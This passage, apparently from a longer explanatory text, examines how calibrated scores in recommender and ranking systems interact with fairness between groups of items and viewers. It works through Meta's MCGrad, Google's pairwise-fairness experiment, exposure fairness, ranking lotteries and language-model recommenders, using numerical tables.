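The ranking models usually predict several responses to each item. For a post in the main Instagram feed, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists the chances that a person will enjoy it, skip it or swipe through all its pictures. A formula then combines the predictions into one number. Meta's engineers published a formula for Explore, which ifding, in *Instagram Explore*, reproduces. Let c, l and s be the predicted probabilities that a person will click on a post, like it or ask to see less of its kind. Leaving out the terms for other responses, the value of the post is

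V = w₁c + w₂l − w₃s

Meta chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. A higher weight on likes raises the ranking of posts that people will probably like. The system sorts the items by V and displays the top ones.

The For You feed on X works similarly. It gathers posts from accounts a person follows and from the rest of the site, predicts several kinds of engagement with each post, and ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. X released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Some services also predict quantities such as watch time, and the theorem about yes-or-no outcomes does not directly apply to these.

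### When order is enough

If a system predicts one response and sorts by it, only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score would leave the list unchanged. Such a system doesn't need calibration, but a given score must still correspond to the same response rate in every group of items. If a score of 0.2 corresponds to a click rate of 30% for one group and 10% for another, sorting by score will put items from the second group too high.

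Once a formula combines the scores with other numbers, their size matters too. In a typical advertising auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the platform multiplies the bid by the probability of a click to get the expected revenue from showing the ad once. Suppose that two ads compete for a place and the model underestimates the click probability of the first:

| | Bid per click | True click probability | Expected revenue | Predicted click probability | Predicted revenue |
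|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $2.00 | 3% | 6 cents | 2% | 4 cents |
| Ad B | $1.00 | 5% | 5 cents | 5% | 5 cents |

Ad A should win, but the platform shows ad B and loses a cent on average each time. The model correctly predicts that people are more likely to click on B, so a test of only the order of its scores would not detect the error. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) makes the same point about standard measures of ranking quality and warns that miscalibration can also distort what advertisers pay.

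If every click probability in an ad auction were doubled, every product of bid and probability would also double, and the same ad would win. A feed that adds predictions together is more sensitive to errors. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 5. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a like has a value of 0.30, and a post with chances of 10% and 5% has a value of 0.35. If the model halves every probability of a like, the values become 0.25 and 0.225, and the wrong post ranks first. The company could compensate by doubling the weight on likes, but no single weight can fix predictions that are too low for one group of items and correct for another.

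*Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) describes a shopping site that ranks sponsored listings by the probability of a sale times the price. An auction item's current bid is never higher than its final price, so using the bid as the price tends to underestimate revenue from auction items, even if the sale probabilities are right.

Training often produces miscalibrated scores. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) gives sampling as one cause. To save computing time, developers may train a model on every click but only a fraction of the items that people ignored. If people click on 1% of items and the developers keep a tenth of the rest, the click rate in the training data is about 9%. LinkedIn corrects its scores in a separate step after training. It also estimates the chance of a click at each of 25 positions in the list, because the same item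 gets more clicks near the top.

### Three meanings of calibration

In work on recommender systems, "calibration" can mean three things: that scores match response rates across all items together, that scores match response rates within each group, or that a list of recommendations reflects the mix of a person's past interests. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck introduced the third idea, called "calibrated recommendations", in 2018.

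The impossibility theorem concerns calibration within groups, but overall calibration is compatible with both balance conditions. In the two-group example, giving everyone a score of 0.41, the overall base rate, satisfies all three conditions.

Steck's property belongs to a list, not to a score. If 70% of the films someone watches are romances and 30% are action films, a list of ten should contain seven romances and three action films. Let p(g) be the share of genre g in the person's history and q(g) its share in the list. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical:

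KL(p, q) = Σ p(g) × log(p(g) / q(g))

The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) finds that most studies follow Steck's approach, which starts from an ordinary ranking and selects items that are both relevant and close to the target mix. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that Steck recommends selecting the items with a greedy algorithm, which adds the best remaining item at each step.

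Calibrated scores do not produce such a list on their own. Suppose that on 70% of evenings this person wants a romance and would enjoy any of them, and on the other 30% wants an action film and would enjoy any of those. The calibrated scores are then 0.7 for every romance and 0.3 for every action film, so a list of the ten highest-scored films contains only romances. A service with no scores could match the person's tastes by picking seven romances and three action films at random.

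The two can be closer when the list is judged by the one film a person will watch from it, as in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023). If the list already has several romances, another adds little, while an action film helps on the evenings when the person wants action. In the paper's model, where the appeal of films in the preferred genre follows an exponential distribution, the best list has Steck's proportions.

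Steck's property compares a list with a history and does not depend on clicks. It therefore involves no true positives, true negatives or base rates, so the theorem does not apply to it, though it can still raise questions of fairness. In *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues call a system unfair if its lists match the interests of some groups less well than those of others. In a later version of the study, *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020), they used two sets of film ratings and sorted people into ten groups by the popularity of the films each person had rated. All the algorithms they tested gave worse-matched lists to the group with the most unusual tastes than to the group with the most mainstream ones. The theorem does not prevent a service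 from fixing this, because the service can fit each list to its viewer's history regardless of how often each group clicks.

### Item groups and viewer groups

The groups in a recommender system can consist of the items it recommends, such as songs by women and songs by men, or of the people who see them, such as men and women who see job adverts. In *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021) call fairness between groups of items producer fairness and fairness between groups of viewers consumer fairness. They cite a study of Facebook in which people were more likely to see adverts for jobs that their own gender already dominated.

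The unit in both cases is one item paired with one viewer, and the pair is positive if the viewer would click on the item when shown it. The base rate of an item group or a viewer group is the share of positive pairs among all pairs that include a member of that group. (Pitoura and colleagues use "base rate" differently, for the share of a group that gets a favourable result.) With the same scores, a conflict can arise for one kind of group and not the other. For example, men and women might click equally often, while both click more on established musicians than on new ones.

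Errors also affect viewers and musicians differently. Showing a viewer a song they don't want wastes some of the viewer's time but gives the musician free publicity. When a viewer never sees a song they would have liked, both lose. Musicians therefore have more reason to care about balance for the positive class than for the negative class.

The base rates in the two-group example are much higher than typical click rates. Low click rates make the differences between scores look small, but the effect on what people see can be just as large. Suppose that a system scores 1,000 pairs with established musicians and 1,000 with new ones, using calibrated scores of 10% and 1%, and shows only the songs that score 10%:

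| | Established musicians | New musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a score of 10% | 300 | 100 |
| Pairs with a score of 1% | 700 | 900 |
| Positive pairs | 37 | 19 |
| Average score of positive pairs | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Share of positive pairs shown | 81% | 53% |

The average scores of the positive pairs differ by less than 3 percentage points, compared with 18 in the two-group example. Yet new musicians reach only about half the listeners who would click on their songs, while established musicians reach four-fifths.

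### Multicalibration

A service that calibrates its scores for men and women may still have scores that are wrong for young women, or for women who use old phones. Multicalibration extends the requirement to a whole collection of groups. For every group h in the collection and every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, member of h) = s

Correcting the scores for one group at a time does not always work, because a correction for one group can upset another. Suppose that four equally large sets of viewers all have a score of 0.5 for some item:

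| | True click rate | Score before | Score after correcting by device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, on phones | 20% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Older, on phones | 40% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Younger, on computers | 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Older, on computers | 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The original scores of 0.5 are calibrated by age, because half of the younger viewers and half of the older viewers click. They are not calibrated by device, because the click rate is 30% on phones and 70% on computers. Changing the scores to 0.3 for phones and 0.7 for computers calibrates them by device, but then only 20% of the younger viewers with a score of 0.3 click, so the scores are no longer calibrated by age.

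*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses to deal with this problem. It corrects an existing model's scores in several rounds, using gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree divides cases into sets with a series of questions and makes a different correction for each set. Gradient boosting adds many small trees, each reducing the errors left by the previous ones.

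MCGrad gives the trees each case's current score as well as its other features, so a tree can pick out a set such as "younger viewers with a score of about 0.3" and correct it. This changes the scores, so the next round uses the new scores as a feature. In the example, a second round could find the error among younger viewers that the first round created. MCGrad stops when another round would make predictions worse on data held back from training. If the first round does not help, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

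Exact multicalibration is out of reach with limited data, so Tax and colleagues use an approximate version:

|E[h(X) × g(S) × (Y − S)]| ≤ α × τ_h

The function h(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and g(S) is 1 for scores in some range and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the group's average error within that range, weighted by how many cases it covers. The number τ_h adjusts for the group's size and how uncertain its outcomes are. A smaller α means better multicalibration.

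Older methods require developers to list the groups they want to protect. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to do so. With MCGrad, developers name only the features that matter, such as age and country, and the trees search for groups that these features define. However, MCGrad can correct an error for a group only if the features help to identify its members.

Hundreds of models at Meta use MCGrad, and together they make over a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues compared it with Platt scaling in A/B tests on live traffic for 27 of the company's models, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24. Platt scaling is a common method that converts scores into probabilities with a single S-shaped curve. Because the curve is the same for everyone, Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged and cannot correct an error that affects only one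 group. MCGrad can reorder cases, which helps explain why it also made the models better at telling positives from negatives.

On another platform at Meta, adding MCGrad reduced the calibration error of 86% of 120 models. But in a second round of data collection, with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. When Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the poor results, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. The tests measured accuracy and calibration, not balance between groups, so they do not show whether MCGrad made any of Meta's models fairer in that sense.

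### Why accuracy helps and more groups do not

A multicalibrated score is still calibrated within each group, so the theorem applies to every pair of groups with different base rates. Adding groups to the collection only adds pairs to which the theorem can apply. Better calibration doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes perfect calibration.

Multicalibration can reduce the conflict indirectly by making the scores more accurate. In the two-group example, giving everyone their group's base rate is enough for calibration within groups. If the scores also have to be calibrated among the people in each group who answered yes and among those who answered no, the only possible scores are 0.8 and 0.2. By Elzayn and Goldin's identity, the greater accuracy lowers the weighted total of the gaps between the groups:

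| Scores | Weighted total | Gap among positives | Gap among negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's base rate | 0.0435 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Answers used for group 1 only | 0.0351 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Answers used for both groups | 0.0298 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| A better question for both groups | 0.0167 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The better question in the last row separates people with a 90% chance of being positive from people with a 10% chance. All four sets of scores are calibrated within both groups, and the total falls as the scores become more accurate.

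The gap among positives, by contrast, doubles when the scorer gets more information about group 1 only, and returns to its original size when the scorer uses the answers for both groups. A music service could easily resemble the second row, with years of data on established musicians and very little on new ones. More data on the established musicians would make its scores more accurate overall but could leave new musicians even further behind.

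### Recommenders built on language models

The systems described so far estimate the probability that a user will respond to each item. Some newer recommenders instead generate an item's name or code one piece at a time. They also give each item a probability, but it is the probability that the item comes next, so the probabilities add up to 1 across all items. If a listener likes 100 songs equally and no others, each song has a 1% chance of coming next, even if the listener would click on each one half the time it was shown. A generator's probabilities can therefore be perfectly calibrated for which item comes next and still be badly wrong as click probabilities.

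*Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, whose system generates codes for adverts. The ten adverts with the highest generation probability and the ten with the highest expected revenue overlapped by only about 2%. Expected revenue also depends on what advertisers pay, so this doesn't prove that the probabilities were miscalibrated. But the team did not consider the generator's scores and its estimates of value comparable enough to average. They combined the two rankings instead, and added a final step that scores each complete candidate. When value estimates guided the generation, the overlap rose to about 30% even before that final step.

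*One Model, Two Markets* (2026) proposes adding λ × log(1 + bid) to the generator's score for showing an advert, where λ controls how much bids count. This multiplies the odds of showing the advert by (1 + bid)^λ, much as an auction multiplies a click probability by a bid. The result reflects expected revenue only if the generator's original odds reflect how people respond.

Another approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for recommendations and for its confidence in them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested four models this way in May 2026 and checked whether the items they recommended were in the catalogue. Average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of items in the catalogue ranged from 39% for toys to 99% for films, so the models were overconfident about toys and underconfident about films. Ravikumar suspects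 that they were rating the quality of their suggestions. Whatever the reason, a service could not use these numbers as probabilities that an item exists, let alone that someone will click on it.

A language model can also rank a list of candidates that the service provides. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models have no standard component for scoring items, and their scores can depend on the wording of the prompt or the labels of the options. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, often did not rank the items usefully. In 46% of the cases where it had the full information, it returned the candidates in their original order or the exact reverse.

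Language models can produce much better scores if developers add a scoring component and train it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models*, did this with a system called DICE, which estimates the probability that each of 20 candidates is the next item a person chooses. They compared it with two earlier systems that also score candidates directly. They then adjusted all three with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. The table gives the average difference between confidence in the top choice and actual accuracy, in percentage points:

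| | Books, before | Books, after | Music, before | Music, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaRec | 10.2 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| InvariRank | 8.9 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| DICE | 6.1 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

A recommender built on a language model can thus have fairly well-calibrated scores, at least for predicting which candidate comes next. But these figures pool all the test cases, so errors in opposite directions for different groups of items or viewers could cancel out.

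## Whether relevant items of both groups are ranked equally high

Researchers who study rankings call an item relevant if the viewer would click on it if shown it. Suppose the 200 members of the two-group example are songs, and one listener's feed has 70 places. If the service fills the places in order of score, it shows the 70 songs that score 0.8. These include 40 of the 50 relevant songs in group 1 (80%), but only 16 of the 32 relevant songs in group 2 (50%).

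These are the same percentages that the threshold of 0.5 produced. Showing the top k items of one pooled list amounts to flagging every item above a threshold determined by the number of places and the scores of the competing items. With 35 places, and ties broken at random, the listener would see 40% of group 1's relevant songs and 25% of group 2's. With 135 places, the figures would be 90% and 75%. The two percentages would be equal only if the feed showed every song or none.

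A pooled list can also exclude a group whose base rate is no lower than the other's. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine a college with 12,000 applicants and 500 places. A model estimates the probability that human reviewers will find each applicant qualified. It has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.01. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives them all 0.1. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are 9.9% for the majority and 10% for the minority. But reviewers who start with the highest scores will fill all 500 places before they reach any of the 200 qualified minority applicants.

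### Comparing items in pairs

Reich and Vijaykumar's method can equalise error rates at one chosen cutoff, but a feed has many cutoffs, because some people stop after three items and others scroll through hundreds. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid choosing a cutoff by looking at two items at a time. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is how often a system ranks an item that the viewer clicks above one that the viewer doesn't click, when both compete for the same viewer at the same moment. For a clicked item from group a and an unclicked item from group b, it is

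P(clicked item ranks above unclicked item | a, b)

Pairwise accuracy is how often a ranking places a clicked item above an unclicked one. It is called intra-group accuracy if both items are from the same group and inter-group accuracy if they are from different groups. A ranking has inter-group pairwise fairness if it ranks clicked items from each group above unclicked items from the other equally often. It has intra-group pairwise fairness if its intra-group accuracy is the same for both groups.

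Beutel and colleagues measure comparisons within a group separately from comparisons between groups, because a single figure can hide that one group is ranked below the other. For example, two lists might each rank three items from group A and three from group B. In the first, the order is A, A, B, A, B, B, and the viewer clicks on the third A. In the second, the order is A, A, A, B, B, B, and the viewer clicks on the first B. Each clicked item ranks above two of the five others, but the second list puts every B below every A, even though the viewer wanted a B.

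In the two-group example, treated as one list with ties split evenly, all four accuracies differ:

| | Against unclicked songs of the same group | Against unclicked songs of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's clicked songs | 80% | 87% |
| Group 2's clicked songs | 72% | 65% |

The 87% comes from the 50 × 68 = 3,400 pairs of a clicked song from group 1 and an unclicked song from group 2. The clicked song has the higher score in 2,560 pairs and the same score in 800. Counting half of the ties gives 2,960 out of 3,400.

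Beutel and colleagues also compare only clicks that led to a similar amount of engagement, such as time spent on the item. Otherwise a system could do well on the measure by promoting clickbait.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed essentially the same measure as inter-group accuracy for scores in general. They called it xAUC, after AUC, a standard measure of how often a score ranks a random positive above a random negative. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to rank defendants who did not reoffend above defendants who later committed a violent crime. The model was calibrated for both races and similarly accurate within each, at 74% for Black defendants and 70% for white ones. Northpointe had used similar within-group accuracy as evidence that COMPAS was fair.

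The model ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black violent reoffender 81% of the time. It ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Kallus and Zhou do not conclude that one should equalise the two figures. When base rates differ, comparing them means assuming that a random innocent person from each group should face the same risk of misranking, however common such people are. They also tested an adjustment that stretches one group's scores until the two figures match. On COMPAS, it lowered overall accuracy only from 74.3% to 73.0%. But if that group's scores were calibrated before the adjustment, they no longer are afterwards.

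### Calibrated scores can pass or fail

Beutel and colleagues proved that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. One counterexample gives every item its group's base rate as its score, which makes the scores calibrated within groups. If the base rates differ, every item in the group with the higher base rate outranks every item in the other. In the two-group example, every song in group 1 would score 0.5 and every song in group 2 would score 0.32. Clicked songs from group 1 would always outrank unclicked songs from group 2, and clicked songs from group 2 would never outrank unclicked songs from group 1, so the inter-group accuracies would be 100% and 0%.

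This result is much weaker than Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because it shows only that calibrated scores can fail the test, not that they must. Suppose half of group A's items are relevant and the scorer identifies them perfectly, giving them 1 and the others 0. In group B, 30% of items are relevant, but the scorer can't tell which, so it gives every item 0.3. The scores are calibrated, the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Yet a relevant item from A (1) always outranks an irrelevant one from B (0.3), and a relevant item from B (0.3) always outranks an irrelevant one from A (0), so inter-group accuracy is 100% in both directions.

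Group B is still worse off in other respects. Its intra-group accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% for group A. If each group has 100 items, items from group A fill all of the first 50 places.

Requiring equal intra-group accuracy as well does not produce an impossibility either. In this example, each group has 110 items, and the base rates are 55% in group A and 45% in group B:

| Score | Group | Items | Relevant items |
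|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | A | 34 | 24 |
| 0.53 | B | 76 | 40 |
| 0.47 | A | 76 | 36 |
| 0.29 | B | 34 | 10 |

The scores are calibrated, apart from rounding. Inter-group accuracy is 64% in both directions, and intra-group accuracy is 60% in both groups. But a feed with 34 places would show 40% of group A's relevant items and none of group B's, while a feed with 110 places would show 40% of group A's and 80% of group B's. Pairwise accuracy covers the whole list, so an advantage for one group at the top can cancel out an advantage for the other further down, where few viewers would scroll.

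A stricter condition, equalised odds, does lead to an impossibility. It requires a feed of any length to show equal shares of the two groups' relevant items, and equal shares of their irrelevant items. Reich and Vijaykumar show that a single score generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and equal meaning of scores when the base rates differ. This result applies to rankings because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. An item's position can serve as its score, and "equal meaning" then requires that, across many lists, items in a given position are equally likely to be relevant whichever group they come from.

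The conflict disappears again if the condition covers only relevant items. Suppose group 2 had 32 songs with a score of 0.8, 32 with 0.2 and 36 with 0. Its base rate would still be 32%, and the scores could still be calibrated. But 80% of its relevant songs would now score 0.8, as in group 1, so a feed of any length would on average show the same share of each group's relevant songs. That may be all musicians want. But to produce such scores, a service would need information that identifies 36 songs in group 2 as certain to be irrelevant.

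These scores would still fail inter-group pairwise fairness, with accuracies of 91% for group 1's clicked songs and 80% for group 2's. Group 1's accuracy would be higher because its clicked songs are compared with group 2's irrelevant songs, many of which score 0. The two measures of whether relevant items rank equally high can therefore give different results for the same list.

*Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) describes the tension between calibration and Google's measure as an extension of the older tension between calibration and error rates. The two are similar, but the examples above show that the ranking version is less strict. The paper also notes that pairwise accuracy counts mistakes between items with very different scores. The measure is therefore open to the inframarginality objection, because items far from any plausible cutoff affect the result.

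### The 2019 experiment at Google

Beutel and colleagues tested their measure on a live Google recommender to see whether the recommender ranked one group of items too low. They do not name the group, which made up about 0.2% of all items.

Ordinary click records are unreliable for this comparison because people can click only on items the existing system shows them, and they click more on items near the top. The team therefore ran a randomised experiment on a small share of requests. For each request, the system picked two candidates at random and put them in second and third place in random order. If the person clicked on one of them, the team could check whether the ranking model would have placed that item above the other.

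They then trained a second model with the same design and an added penalty. The penalty is calculated from pairs of items from different groups, one clicked and one unclicked. It grows with the correlation between the clicked item's group and the amount by which its score exceeds the unclicked item's. The model is therefore penalised during training if it distinguishes clicked items more easily in one group. They used half of the experimental data for the penalty and the other half for evaluation.

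| Advantage of other items over the small group | Original model | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Pairs from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The percentages compare accuracies, which Google did not publish. In the original model, clicked items from outside the small group ranked above unclicked items from inside it about 1.36 times as often as clicked items from inside ranked above unclicked items from outside. The gap for pairs from the same group seems less concerning. Items in the small group were often very similar and so harder to tell apart, and the gap disappeared when the team removed the most similar pairs.

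The penalty closed the inter-group gap partly by making the model less accurate for other items. The model had been unusually accurate when ranking them against items from the small group, and that accuracy fell to roughly its level when ranking them against each other.

Beutel and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked an item from the small group above one from outside it, regardless of which one the viewer preferred. The original model did this about as often as people preferred the small group's item, which was less than half the time at most levels of engagement. The new model did it considerably more often, showing the group's items more than their click rates alone would justify so that the people who wanted them would find them. The team considered this a reasonable trade-off until models become more accurate.

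Overall engagement stayed about the same in most of their live tests, which they found reassuring. But this is weak evidence about how much harm the penalty does, because the group made up only 0.2% of items, and even bad recommendations for those items might not noticeably change the total.

Much later research has worked on the measure and the training method. Narasimhan and colleagues extended pairwise fairness from clicks to any pair in which one item is more relevant than the other, according to *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020). *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) points out that Google's penalty does not guarantee pairwise fairness, because it uses score differences as a proxy for which item ranks higher. That paper and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) instead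 adjust the order after training.

*Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) argues that equal inter-group accuracy and equal intra-group accuracy are not enough. Suppose a hiring system ranks qualified women above unqualified women 80% of the time, but above unqualified men only 60% of the time, and the same holds with the sexes reversed. The system has both kinds of pairwise fairness, but the paper would still count the difference between 80% and 60% as unfair. It is hard to say who could complain, since men and women face the same odds.

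### From small gaps in relevance to large gaps in attention

Pairwise accuracy treats a mistake at the top of a list like a mistake at the bottom. People pay far more attention to the top, so Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure how much attention an item can expect. If vⱼ is the share of viewers who look at position j, then

Exposure of an item = Σ P(item is in position j) × vⱼ

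A common assumption is that attention falls off with position j as 1/log₂(1 + j). The second position then gets 63% as much attention as the first, and the sixth gets 36%.

Singh and Joachims give the example of a website that ranks six software engineers for employers. The three men would suit 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75%. Sorting by these relevance scores puts all the men first. With the attention formula above, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men, although their average relevance is only three percentage points lower. (The paper gives 30%, but its formula implies 45%.) The large gap comes from sorting, and better calibration would not reduce it, because the example assumes that the scores are exactly right.

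"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" considers three rules for sharing attention between groups. The groups can receive equal average exposure, average exposure in proportion to their average relevance, or clicks in proportion to their average relevance. With only six people to rank, there may be no single order that satisfies the chosen rule exactly. The method therefore finds the best probability of putting each person in each position, then uses those probabilities to draw an order at random.

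In the job example, equal exposure lowers a standard measure of ranking quality by less than half a percent. But the rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and about half of the list would then be useless to employers. Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids this.

Both rules run into exact impossibility results when the base rates differ. Suppose relevant items get an average exposure of y in both groups, and irrelevant items get an average exposure of x in both. As with statistical parity, equal exposure overall then requires y = x, so relevant items can get no more attention than irrelevant ones. A group with base rate p has an average exposure of x + p(y − x), so exposure proportional to the base rate requires

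x/p₁ + (y − x) = x/p₂ + (y − x)

which holds only if x = 0. In that case irrelevant items get no attention at all, which would take perfect prediction unless the list also hides many relevant items. Anyone who wants to divide attention fairly between groups with different base rates must therefore usually accept that relevant items, or irrelevant ones, get different treatment in the two groups.

These rules also depend on knowing how much attention each position gets. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that looks different from its neighbours draws more attention than expected for its position. A list could therefore satisfy the rules and still divide attention unfairly.

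### Ranking by lottery

Sorting seems especially harsh when the scores are uncertain. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) gives the example of two products with ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8. The first is only slightly more likely to be the better product, but a sorted list puts it above the second every time. The paper proposes that if item A has a 60% chance of being at least as good as item B, A should rank at least as high as B at least 60% of the time.

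Thompson sampling satisfies their version of this principle for whole rankings. For each item, the system randomly draws a merit value from the range the evidence supports, with likelier values drawn more often, and then sorts the items by these values. An item with a 10% chance of being among the five best therefore has a 10% chance of being ranked in the top five. A company that finds this too costly can instead guarantee each item a fraction of that chance.

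When Singh and colleagues simulated film recommendations, ranking quality fell only slightly, by less than one percentage point in their main test and by at most 2% in the most extreme settings they tried. They acknowledge that the industry would consider a 2% loss substantial.

They also tried the lottery at a computer science conference in 2020, where a website recommended papers to people attending online. It gave 213 people sorted lists and 248 people lists drawn by lottery. The lottery spread attention more evenly, roughly halving the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Both groups of people looked at about 11 pages of recommendations on average, but those with lottery lists read 28% fewer abstracts, added 41% fewer papers to their calendars and saved more bookmarks. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the test was too small to show whether the lottery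 made the recommendations worse.

In principle, fairness can make recommendations much less useful. Singh and colleagues describe a job site that recommends one candidate. The site can identify the only good candidate in the majority group. One minority candidate is slightly better, but the site can't tell which of, say, 100 people it is. Because the known candidate is certainly not the best, a fair lottery would have to pick one of the 100 at random, and 99% of the time it would recommend someone unsuitable. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the site would have a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates, though an employer who needed to hire someone immediately would probably disagree.

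They also discuss why a lottery may seem less fair for a single important decision than for a feed. If two equally good candidates compete for one job, a coin toss gives them equal chances, but one of them still doesn't get the job. When a feed ranks the same items thousands of times, the differences in their positions average out. Outsiders can also check statistically whether a website randomises its lists, which is nearly impossible for a single hiring decision.

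Whether the lottery can give a different order from sorting depends on how merit is defined. If a song's merit is its probability of a click, and the service knows that probability exactly, the two orders are the same. If merit is whether this listener would actually click, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of no click, so the orders can differ.

Rastogi and Joachims take the second view. They regard a lottery among relevant items as the standard of fairness but don't think the ranking itself has to be random. They require that, for every k, the first k places contain the same expected share of each group's relevant items. Their method sorts each group by score and merges the two lists, always adding the next item from whichever group keeps the shares closest together. It relies on calibration within groups, because a group's calibrated scores add up to its expected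 number of relevant items.

The table applies these ideas to the 70 places in the two-group example and treats all places as equally visible. In the lottery, each song is marked relevant with a probability equal to its score, and the service fills the places at random from the songs marked relevant.

| How the service fills 70 places | Places for group 1 | Places for group 2 | Group 1's relevant songs shown | Group 2's relevant songs shown | Relevant songs in the feed |
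|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 56 |
| Exposure proportional to base rate | 43 | 27 | 69% | 54% | 52 |
| Equal shares of relevant songs | 37 | 33 | 59% | 58% | 48 |
| Equal exposure | 35 | 35 | 56% | 59% | 47 |
| Lottery by score | 43 | 27 | 58% | 43% | 43 |
| Pure chance | 35 | 35 | 35% | 35% | 29 |

The lottery narrows the gap between the groups but doesn't close it, because it ignores which group a song belongs to. It also shows a smaller share of both groups' relevant songs than Rastogi and Joachims's method does. Their method shows the listener about 8 fewer relevant songs than sorting does. It includes 13 songs from group 2 that score 0.2 while leaving out 13 songs from group 1 that score 0.8, and the musicians behind the omitted songs would have good reason to object.

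Rastogi and Joachims reply that the service is uncertain about group 2 partly because it has so little data. When it shows more of the group's songs, it learns which ones people like. Better predictions would then reduce the gap without taking places from anyone because of their group.

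## Scores calibrated on average but unfair within each list

Calibration within groups is measured across all of a group's items, pooled from every list, but an item competes only with others in its own list. If a group's scores are too low in some lists and too high in others, the errors can cancel out when pooled and still put items in the wrong order within individual lists.

### A calibrated score that gets the order wrong

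Suppose a music service makes 100 lists for folk listeners and 100 for pop listeners. Each list has one song by a new musician and one by an established musician.

| Listeners | Musician | Score | True click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | New | 0.40 | 50% |
| Folk | Established | 0.45 | 45% |
| Pop | New | 0.40 | 30% |
| Pop | Established | 0.80 | 80% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. New musicians' songs all score 0.40, and 80 of the 200 (40%) would get a click. Established musicians' songs score 0.45 or 0.80, and their click rates are 45% and 80%. Yet the established musician comes first in all 200 lists, even though folk listeners prefer the new one. New musicians' scores are too high among pop listeners, but this doesn't help them because 0.40 is still far below 0.80.

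Adding 0.06 to every new musician's score would fix the order. New musicians would come first in the folk lists, with 0.46 against 0.45, and the order of the pop lists would stay the same. If each listener saw only the top song, the expected number of clicks would rise from 125 to 130. But the scores would no longer be calibrated, since only 40% of the songs with a score of 0.46 would get a click.

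The service could keep calibration and fix the order by calibrating separately for folk and pop listeners, which would give new musicians scores of 0.50 and 0.30 respectively. The multicalibration method that Tax and colleagues describe could do this if one of its features distinguished the two groups.

*Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, a 2023 paper by Hannah Korevaar and colleagues at Meta, has a model in its appendix in which the scores underrate one group relative to the other in every list. Each query, meaning a request for a ranked list, is one of two kinds, and the scorer can't tell which. With the paper's settings, items that score 0.4 have these chances of being relevant:

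| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of query | 60% | 44% |
| Second kind of query | 36% | 28% |

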